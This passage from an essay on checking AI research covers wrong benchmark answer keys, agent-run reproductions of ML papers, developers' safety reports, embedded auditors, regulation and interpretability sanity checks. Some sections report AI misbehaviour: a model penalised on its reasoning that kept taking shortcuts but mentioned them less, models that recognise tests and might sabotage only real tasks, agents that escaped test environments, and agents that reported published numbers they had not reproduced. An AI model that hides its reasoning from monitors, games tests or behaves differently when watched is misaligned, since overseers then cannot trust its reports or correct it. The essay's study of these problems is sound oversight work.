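Answer keys written by experts can be just as unreliable. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Its makers accepted only questions that leading AI models had answered wrongly, a filter that questions with incorrect keys pass easily. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

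FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, noticed odd answers while using the exam. It used its software and human experts to check the chemistry and biology questions, and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, did its own check and put the error rate at 18 per cent.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, AI models attempted each question eight times, and an internal panel made the decision. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions.

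| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The panel accepted a question unchanged only if it saw no serious ambiguity, so many of the 73 per cent it did not accept unchanged may still have had sound answers. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues take these gains as support for their corrections. The gains are weaker support than they appear, because the reviewers had used AI models' answers to help find and repair the errors, so the new key was likely to agree with AI models more often. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which develops such models.

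Their treatment of the 689 uncertain questions is a useful precedent. They kept the questions in the dataset under a separate label and recorded why each was in doubt and what kind of expert might resolve it.

### What happened to the published scores

Of these results, only HAL's runs with the leaked TAU-bench examples were clearly withdrawn, and the team found the problem before publishing its paper. Most of the others are still public, with varying amounts of warning.

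In November 2026, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website showed both the automatic and the manually corrected CORE-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.5. It showed only automatic scores for the lower-ranked agents, although the same grading faults may have lowered those scores too. In May, the site's separate page on the scaffold, *Claude Code*, still listed only the uncorrected score. By contrast, when the Protein Data Bank's managers fixed their software for checking small molecules, they recalculated the report on every entry.

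The leaderboard also still ranked agents on the original TAU-bench Airline, where the top score was 56 per cent. Its front page did not warn that members of the same team had found half the tasks faulty. The leaderboard still used a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified too, and listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 68 per cent on it with a scaffold for which the paper had reported 54. The front page did not explain the change. By then the team had stopped adding new models to work on measuring agents' reliability.

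OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results for it. In February 2026, Epoch improved its test set-up, which raised scores significantly. It then retested important models and dropped the older results from its default chart. Scores in developers' old announcements are also hard to compare because companies left out tasks that would not run on their systems. GPT-5's score covers 477 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489, and later Anthropic models' scores cover all 500.

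Humanity's Last Exam has an original and a revised version, and FutureHouse has released a smaller, checked set, so a score is hard to interpret unless its publisher names the version. Reports of benchmark faults are scattered across papers, blogs and social media posts. Kirgis and colleagues propose a single public register of each benchmark's known problems.

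## Automated reproduction of machine-learning papers

Correcting an answer key fixes the scores, but it doesn't show whether an experiment gives the same result when somebody else runs it. In 2026 several groups used AI agents to test this on collections ranging from 36 papers to more than 2,000. This work is the closest AI parallel to PDB-REDO's automatic refitting of old crystal structures, but it is much harder to automate. PDB-REDO starts from measurements in a standard format and needed about nine processor-hours per structure in its first large test. An agent that reruns a machine-learning paper may have to install outdated software, work out which script produced which table, and train a model.

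### An open contest

The largest effort, the Open Reproductions initiative, covered papers from ICML 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Hugging Face and alphaXiv ran it from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants chose a paper, had a coding agent try to reproduce it and published a logbook of what the agent did.

In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, its instructions for the agents, Hugging Face told them to take a paper's main claims one at a time and log the exact commands and output. They had to attempt a paper even if its authors had released no code. They could run a small experiment if a proper one was not feasible, but had to label the result "toy" and say what had prevented the proper one.

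An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim. Under the rules in Hugging Face (2026), a full reproduction or falsification earned two points, a toy reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. The categories below overlap.

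| Outcome | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 11% (242 papers) |

Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because materials were missing or the tests were too small. The organisers contacted authors about problems. By the time Abid wrote, authors had confirmed several findings and begun corrections.

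The points system rewarded volume and gave no points for a verdict of "undecided". In a reply to ProCreations, who came second, another user recalculated the leaderboard from its public data. The top account had filed 363 logbooks in the 19-day contest, with 1,770 claims verified, 160 falsified, and only 11 marked as toy results or inconclusive. The organisers checked the prize-winners' results themselves.

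### Audits that authors could answer

Two conferences made authors' replies part of the audit. At one of them, the machine-learning systems conference MLSys 2026, Juncheng Yang deployed an agent to check the code and other materials behind papers. Authors fixed or explained the problems it found, and the agent checked their responses. For some papers, it read training logs that the authors had supplied instead of repeating the training (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*).

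Dong and colleagues ran a similar audit at another conference, STAI-X 2026, on 36 accepted papers:

1. The authors filled in a checklist with a row for each table or figure, giving the command to run, the expected output and anything that could not be reproduced.
2. An agent read the code and ran what it could, with a limit of 30 minutes per result. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything.
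3. Human reviewers approved each request before the authors received it.
4. The authors replied or revised their materials. The agents checked again, and a person decided whether to close the issue.

The conference would not publish a paper in its proceedings until all issues were resolved. That gave it the kind of leverage journals gained over crystallographers by requiring accession codes.

The audit covered 133 tables and figures. The agent got no fresh output for 85 of them, but it judged that 68 of these needed nothing from the authors. For example, a ten-hour experiment cannot finish in 30 minutes, even if nothing is wrong with the paper. Of the 48 that produced output, three needed an explanation or repair because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

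After human review, ten papers received 20 requests in total, and one paper received nine of them. Most of the requests were about missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts.

| How the issue was closed | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the revised code successfully | 9 |
| The agent confirmed that the missing code had arrived, without fully reproducing the result | 6 |
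| Reviewers closed it against the agent's advice, with no further reply from the authors | 2 |
| The authors explained further and reviewers checked | 3 |

Closing an issue therefore did not always mean that the result had been reproduced. In one case the reviewer accepted a figure of running times because it could be redrawn from the authors' measurements, although nobody had repeated all the timings.

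### Preparing the materials for the next person

An agent that gets old code working has usually made dozens of small decisions, and the next agent has to make them again. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), at Google and the University of Waterloo, tested whether recording those decisions helps. They randomly selected 50 papers from 241 at ICML 2026 that had code and experiments. They dropped 14 that had missing materials, needed too much computing power or relied on closed models, which left 36.

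The first step was to find out which scores could be reproduced. Five people reran each experiment on separate servers, with help from coding agents, and had to choose any unspecified settings before seeing the scores.

| Outcome of the human runs | Scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the published score | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Ran, but disagreed with it | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing materials, broken dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
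| Blocked by computing needs or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

To decide what counts as agreement, Wang and colleagues put a range around the average of the five runs. It extends on each side by the larger of

2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 1 per cent of the average,

where s is the standard deviation of the runs. Suppose they gave 79, 80, 80, 80 and 81. Then s is 0.71, and a score between 77.85 and 82.15 agrees. If all five gave exactly 80, the second term would still allow anything from 79.2 to 80.8. CORE-Bench had no such minimum, which is why it failed some correct answers. A score above the range also counts as a failure, because the aim is to obtain the same result and not a better one.

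The 1,029 reproducible scores became the tasks. For each paper, Claude Opus 5 packaged repaired code, installation scripts, a launcher for each experiment and a guide explaining its choices. Four AI models then attempted every task in fresh sessions, three times from the authors' original materials and three times from the package. A separate auditing agent checked that the models had measured their scores and not copied them.

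Average success rose from 76.4 to 92.6 per cent. The difference between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9, so much of it had come from how well they filled gaps in the materials. The models also cost about 20 per cent less to run, excluding the cost of preparing the packages.

People had already reproduced all 1,029 scores, but agents working from the original materials initially failed on nearly a quarter of them. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a failed rerun as evidence against a paper.

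### When code, weights or computing power are missing

Wang and colleagues studied papers with usable code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test built on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large conference, also includes papers without usable code. For each paper, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues chose one result in advance, from the experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the central claim. They also set a tolerance and a limit on computation. One target was 79.42 per cent accuracy on a standard set of satellite images.

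The papers were sorted by what their authors had released. If the authors did not release a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, the agent has to train the model itself.

| Released by the authors | Left for the agent to do | Papers | Best agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | run the experiment | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | train the model first | 33 | 27% |
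| No code | write the method from the paper | 33 | 15% |

Claude Sonnet 5 graded each attempt from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counted as a reproduction. It treated the agent's report as unproven, traced each number to the run that produced it and compared the settings with the paper's. It could recalculate a score from saved outputs but did not rerun the experiment. An agent that copied the paper's number or wrote it into the code got zero. Four agents tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded.

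More computing power would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of their budget. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Salunkhe and colleagues deliberately used a simple scaffold and did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents would likely do better. They cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. That rate is much higher than any of their agents achieved, but the papers were different.

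Computing power limited other projects. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to rerun all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. A full reproduction cost a median of about $8,900, and 17 papers would each have cost more than $100,000, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. At those prices, most auditors will settle for less than a full rerun. A toy experiment, a check of the original training logs and a rerun of the cheapest configuration are all reasonable substitutes, but they test different things, and readers can't tell from the verdict "reproduced" alone which one the auditor used.

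Closed AI models raise a similar problem, since a developer can change or withdraw them. Open Reproductions let participants substitute a comparable open model, and counted the result as a full reproduction if the original model was not the paper's main contribution. Getting the same finding with a different model is some evidence that it holds more widely, but a failure to reproduce it may be due to the change of model rather than an error in the original paper.

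### False accusations

Salunkhe and colleagues note that the Open Reproductions organisers rechecked every claimed falsification and rejected some. In one case, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. At STAI-X, an agent reported that a calculation was missing when it was elsewhere in the submitted code, and a human reviewer caught the error.

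Agents' audit results also vary between runs. Dong and colleagues repeated their first audit three times on the ten papers that had received requests. The agent flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results as needing action from the authors. When it was given blank checklists instead of the authors' answers, the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27. Some of the extra requests would have been for things the authors had already explained.

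Reading code may be safer than running it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 87 papers with their code, and used a second pass to try to refute its findings. The audit reported 609 discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers examined 120 of them and judged 1.7 per cent incorrect, or 10 per cent incorrect or trivial. If the 1.7 per cent rate held for all 609, about ten would be incorrect. That is a good record for software, but an author wrongly accused would still want a way to respond.

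Auditors can also err in the paper's favour. Dong and colleagues cite a study of social science papers in which agents that couldn't reproduce anything because materials were missing sometimes reported the published numbers. RECLAIM's grader agreed with human graders at an F1 of 0.82, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If precision and recall were equal, the human graders would have rejected about 13 of its 73 successes. But only one person graded each attempt, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

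*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best AI checkers of policy-evaluation research went from finding about 30 per cent of errors to 99 per cent in about 18 months. These figures measure recall, so a checker could score 99 per cent and still raise many false alarms. The paper measured precision with an earlier model.

Headline failure rates need as much care as individual accusations. Three projects rechecked papers from ICML 2026 and got very different figures.

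| Project | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAI | papers with more than 80% of claims reproduced | 8 of 105 (8%) |
| Open Reproductions | papers fully reproduced | 266 of 2,226 (12%) |
| ReproBridge, human runs | single scores reproduced | 1,029 of 1,463 (70%) |

The projects used different papers, and reproducing one score is easier than reproducing most of a paper's claims. SAI also counted code that would not run and missing files, as well as results that did not match. The figure in the Chinese article is therefore better evidence that authors release incomplete materials than evidence of a credibility crisis, which is how the article presents it.

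### What a matching number leaves open

A successful rerun shows that the released materials produce the published number, but the paper may still describe the experiment wrongly. One STAI-X checklist included an instruction to assemble a table from saved results. In all three audits with the checklist, the agent followed that instruction and did not rerun the experiments. In one of the audits without the checklist, the agent traced the table back to the code that generated the data. The numbers matched, but the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

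Open Reproductions confirmed several problems of this kind. One paper's code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. In another, filler tokens that pad texts to equal length distorted the evaluation. Rerunning the original code would repeat such a distortion, just as rerunning Chang's conversion program would have reversed the signs again. Other experiments ended before counterexamples appeared. Abid concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions and judge how a method behaves over longer runs.

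The STAI-X results also suggest that an agent might do better to examine the code first without the authors' guidance, so that their checklist does not narrow its search. It could then use their answers to decide which findings are worth raising.

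## Safety results published by AI developers

The organisers of STAI-X could refuse to publish a paper until its authors had answered the audit, but they could not make a company answer one before announcing that its new AI model is safe to release. Developers usually argue this in a report on their own website, and they decide how much of the evidence to include.

### A finding about unmentioned shortcuts

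Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts, such as rigging a test instead of solving the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning as well. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less often but kept taking them.

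The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main ones:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Frequency of words associated with shortcuts | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that the penalty had caused the change.

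Nobody can recompute these results from the percentages. For a data check, an outsider would need:

- the tasks, and the versions of the model from the start and end of training
- the transcripts, including the reasoning and the finished solutions
- the grader that identified shortcuts and the one that decided whether the model had mentioned them, with their instructions
- the counts behind each percentage.

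The counts matter because 36.4 per cent could mean 364 shortcuts out of 1,000 or 4 out of 11. The published figures are also hard to reconcile without the graders. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 per cent increase means it took 1,260 at the end. The shortcuts it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. That is a drop of only 10 per cent, although words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent. Both figures could be right if, for example, the model still mentioned most shortcuts but in fewer words, and the transcripts would show whether it did.

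Even a full set of transcripts could not prove that the penalty caused the change, because the two training runs being compared may differ by chance. A proper replication would require several new runs with the penalty and several without. Outsiders cannot retrain Google's model, but they can try similar experiments on open models.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did this for a different safety finding, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their researchers had used invented documents to teach a model what its grader liked and what some other authority, such as users or the law, preferred. They did this at several stages of training to see whether the model increasingly sided with the grader. vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The original finding may still be correct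 for OpenAI's model. But vigji released the code and every output, so anyone can recheck the negative result.

### Less evidence for bigger claims

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that AI results become less reproducible as more depends on them. They rate five kinds of claim:

| Claim | Consequences | What outsiders usually get |
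|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a standard image test | low to moderate | code, weights and a fixed test set |
| Score on a knowledge benchmark | moderate | often the questions |
| Share of harmful requests refused | high | a summary statistic |
| Experts could not get dangerous help with weapons | very high | a description without the protocol |
| The model poses little risk to society | shapes government policy | almost no traceable method |

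The first two claims describe a score. Developers use the others to argue that a model is safe enough, which also requires a threshold and a reason for choosing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as an example, and consider its disclosure the most cooperative of its kind so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes evaluated the model independently. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

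Their ratings are judgements, not counts of published claims, and are probably too generous to the less consequential research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Of the full papers on reasoning models, 21.2 per cent disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Neither detail is dangerous to publish. Some of the gaps in developers' safety reports may likewise be due to poor habits, which would be easy to fix.

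Vishwarupe and colleagues want the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, describe exactly what they tested, and assign the evidence to one of three tiers. They invented the paper used in the examples below to illustrate the rule.

| Evidence | When authors may use this tier | What they may claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | the default | the full result | refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94% |
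| Confidential | release would be risky, but reviewers can examine the evidence privately | a strong but qualified result | the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts |
| Restricted | even private review is impossible | background information only | 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation in incidents |

Authors could therefore keep evidence secret, but they would have to weaken their conclusions. In the first year, the rule would add five questions to the conference's checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review confidential evidence for at most five papers. Labels and penalties, including rejection, would begin in the third year.

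One objection to the rule is that companies do not need NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work there because peer review gives it a legitimacy that their own websites cannot. This is true of some research papers, but Google published its finding about shortcuts in a company report, which the rule would not cover. Critics also worry that a stricter rule would drive companies away. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that a claim too secret even for confidential review does not deserve the conference's endorsement.

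Few people are qualified to sit on the confidential panel, and many of them have worked with the companies they would be judging. The proposal excludes anyone who has collaborated with the authors in the previous five years. This would protect the panel's independence but could leave too few reviewers for some subjects.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

Developers withhold evidence for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

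Prompts that draw out instructions for a biological weapon will still be dangerous in a year, so delaying their release does little good. Restricting access to them works better. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which gave the public a second opinion without Anthropic having to publish its tests. Delay is more useful for software flaws, and security response teams already examine exploits privately before anyone announces them.

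To keep a test's questions from leaking into training data, developers could show them only to selected outsiders while the test is in use, and publish them after retiring it. Encrypting the material, as the Princeton team did with its agent logs, is a lighter protection.

Developers may keep a model's full reasoning and the details of its training as trade secrets because competitors could learn from them. An outside auditor can read this material and report whether it supports the developer's conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, along with an outside review by METR. Publishing the material after a delay, like the Protein Data Bank's one-year hold, might also work because developers replace their models so quickly.

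A company that publishes a failure can face lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Delaying publication only postpones this risk, and an auditor's report could become further evidence against the company. Some legal protection for companies that disclose failures promptly would help more than any of the three remedies.

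Evidence from real user conversations may contain personal information, which does not become less private with time. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by letting ethics boards review identifiable patient data that the public never sees. AI auditors could work under similar rules. Tests with invented tasks do not raise this problem.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model may recognise a test because, for example, the scenario seems artificial or resembles tests it saw in training. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, which concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

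Suppose a model sabotages 5 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will find about five cases of sabotage, a rate of 0.5 per cent, when the rate in real use is 5 per cent. Even if the evaluator published every prompt, transcript and setting, outsiders who regraded the answers and reran the test would still get about 0.5 per cent. As with Chang's reversed data, a consistent record would lead to a wrong conclusion.

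Transcripts can help if the model writes that it seems to be in a test. Google's finding is a reason not to rely on this, because it suggests that training can make a model mention a behavior less often without reducing the behavior. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew that when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark, CoTControl, did not exist yet.

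Anthropic's 2025 report has a section on its models' limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation, and Google's has one on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But an argument that a model is not clever enough to hide its behaviour will weaken as models improve.

Even with more realistic tests, evaluators also need to see how a model behaves when it is doing real work, and much of that evidence exists only inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Outsiders who receive only the finished model cannot check for those risks.

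### Auditors inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four groups, in November. One group is Transluce, the non-profit lab that makes Docent, the program the Princeton team used to search agent transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

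| | Terms of the six-week pilot |
|---|---|
| What Transluce can see | a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI; their raw reasoning; selected private tests; many earlier transcripts |
| Who decides on further access | OpenAI, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Who pays | OpenAI covers computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce |
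| What Transluce can publish | its own conclusions, but nothing about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| Who receives the full version | the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce can examine the kind of evidence missing from Google's published percentages. Readers will still have to trust Transluce's judgement where OpenAI asks for redactions, although Transluce can tell them if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

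Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a second, longer placement, in which a team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens when OpenAI itself uses the models, and whether the reasoning involved would be detectable. The third question bears directly on evaluation awareness, because a model at work inside the company has less reason to think it is being tested.

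Neither pilot matches the September promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but considers the agreements weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits on access may prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding. If so, a report from Apollo that identifies no problem would be only weak evidence that none exists.

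Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. That would make it harder for a company to present a narrow inspection as general approval. An auditor assigned to Google's shortcut finding, for example, would have to report whether the transcripts supported the 36.4 per cent figure.

Auditors also need to be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, addressed this in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter would bar evaluators from being owned by leading AI companies, doing other significant business with them, or accepting payment that depends on the findings. The Forum also has a fuller standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report the conditions of its pilot.

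The Forum's critics doubt that these rules go far enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many Forum members share funders and staff with the AI industry and with charities linked to effective altruism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. Such ties do not show that any particular finding is biased. But Bak-Coleman also argues that evaluators may soften their findings to be invited back, which applies even to those who take no money. Transluce needs OpenAI's agreement to return for the fuller assessment it hopes to do in early 2027. It also founded and chairs the Forum, so it will be reporting against a standard that its own association wrote.

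The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also chose who audited each company, evaluators would have less reason to please the companies. The body would still need some way to make developers give evaluators access.

### Who could make developers disclose

AI developers do not depend on journals as crystallographers did, and most of their promises have been voluntary, which makes them easier to break. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information, apparently breaking such promises.

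Reporting standards at least define what a complete report should contain. STREAM, published in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain how the test relates to a real threat, how they graded the answers and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for academic evaluations and want journal editors and funders to enforce it. Funders have leverage over university researchers but little over companies that pay for their own research.

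Governments have more. The table compares the main voluntary standards with the laws of the European Union and California.

| Standard or law | What it asks for | Who sees it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | methods and results of chemical and biological tests | readers of the developer's report | no |
| AEF-1 | the conditions under which an outside evaluator worked | readers of the evaluator's report | no |
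| EU AI Act | evaluations of the most powerful models, with documentation of methods and results | the EU's AI Office, on request | yes |
| California's SB 53 | a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | the public, with redactions | yes, for large developers |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest parallel to those of the journals, because a company that wants European customers cannot avoid the regulator by publishing elsewhere. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent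 outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The European system mainly gives evidence to officials, whereas crystallographers' deposits are open to everyone. Officials can keep hazardous material and trade secrets confidential, but they are far fewer than the people who could check an open deposit. Many of the errors in protein structures were found because a rival, a student or a programmer testing new software happened to look.

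California's law gives the public more to read, but a summary of a risk assessment need not include the transcripts behind it, which makes it harder to check. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would threaten public safety or security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator or court could therefore ask for the missing passages after the company had replaced the model, but the law does not require the company to keep the old model working for new tests.

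## Interpretability results and the missing right answer

Outsiders can regrade saved transcripts long after a developer has withdrawn a model. But they need the network itself to check a claim about how it works inside, because the evidence comes from reading and changing its activations. Researchers who study open models can share everything needed for this check, though they seldom know the correct explanation, and several common tests give good scores to wrong ones.

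### Features and their labels

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are weighted combinations of activations that each correspond to one concept. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a simpler second network that turns each list of activations x into a much longer list z, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the average of

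‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the squared error in rebuilding. The second is λ times the sum of the sizes of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each position in z is one feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the assumption behind this, which is that accurate rebuilding from few features will yield the concepts that the network really uses. Nothing in the formula rewards that directly.

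An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, scores the labels. The language model writes a label based on texts that activate the feature, then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct.

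*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that features describe activations in isolation. Researchers therefore use circuits to explain how a network combines features.

### What a full deposit would hold

Much of the raw material is already public. Developers have released the weights of models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, and researchers have released autoencoders trained on both. Anyone can browse features and their labels on the website Neuronpedia. Open-source software can trace circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters and display them there.

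A label is a conclusion, however, like a structure model. Suppose a researcher claims that one feature in Gemma 2 represents baseball. A full deposit would let outsiders run several different checks:

| Contents | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| The exact network and layer, the autoencoder's weights and the feature's number | recompute the feature on any text |
| The autoencoder's training data, settings and random seed | train another one and see whether the feature returns |
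| The texts behind the label, the held-out texts, and the labelling model's instructions | recompute the label's score |
| Every intervention, with its strength and the network's outputs | repeat it |
| The same scores for random features or a random network | judge whether the result is unusual |
| The number of features, labels and strengths that the researcher tried | allow for luck |

Looking for the feature in a newly trained autoencoder would be a demanding test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can behave alike without reproducing the same features. Even simply rerunning a study can go wrong. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that tried to rerun interpretability studies and often failed because software was missing. In one case, it got a score of 0.72 on all three attempts, while the original score was 0.66.

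### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested label scores on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on both the original and randomized models, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 label them.

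For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when the team replaced the input words with fresh noise each time. The labels for the random networks may well have been accurate, because many of those features responded to just one or a few words, which are easy to describe. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but this did not happen in the random networks. Measuring that range could therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones when the label scores could not.

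Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, each of the four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Like the ordinary R value, the share of variation explained is a weak check because training improves it directly.

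They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random or nearly so.

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing what the model recalls | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the restricted versions was only partly random, because its features could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting directions. A feature that began at right angles to a real concept could therefore end up partly aligned with it. Still, a good score on a measure that barely differs between the two columns is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

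*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result.

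### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

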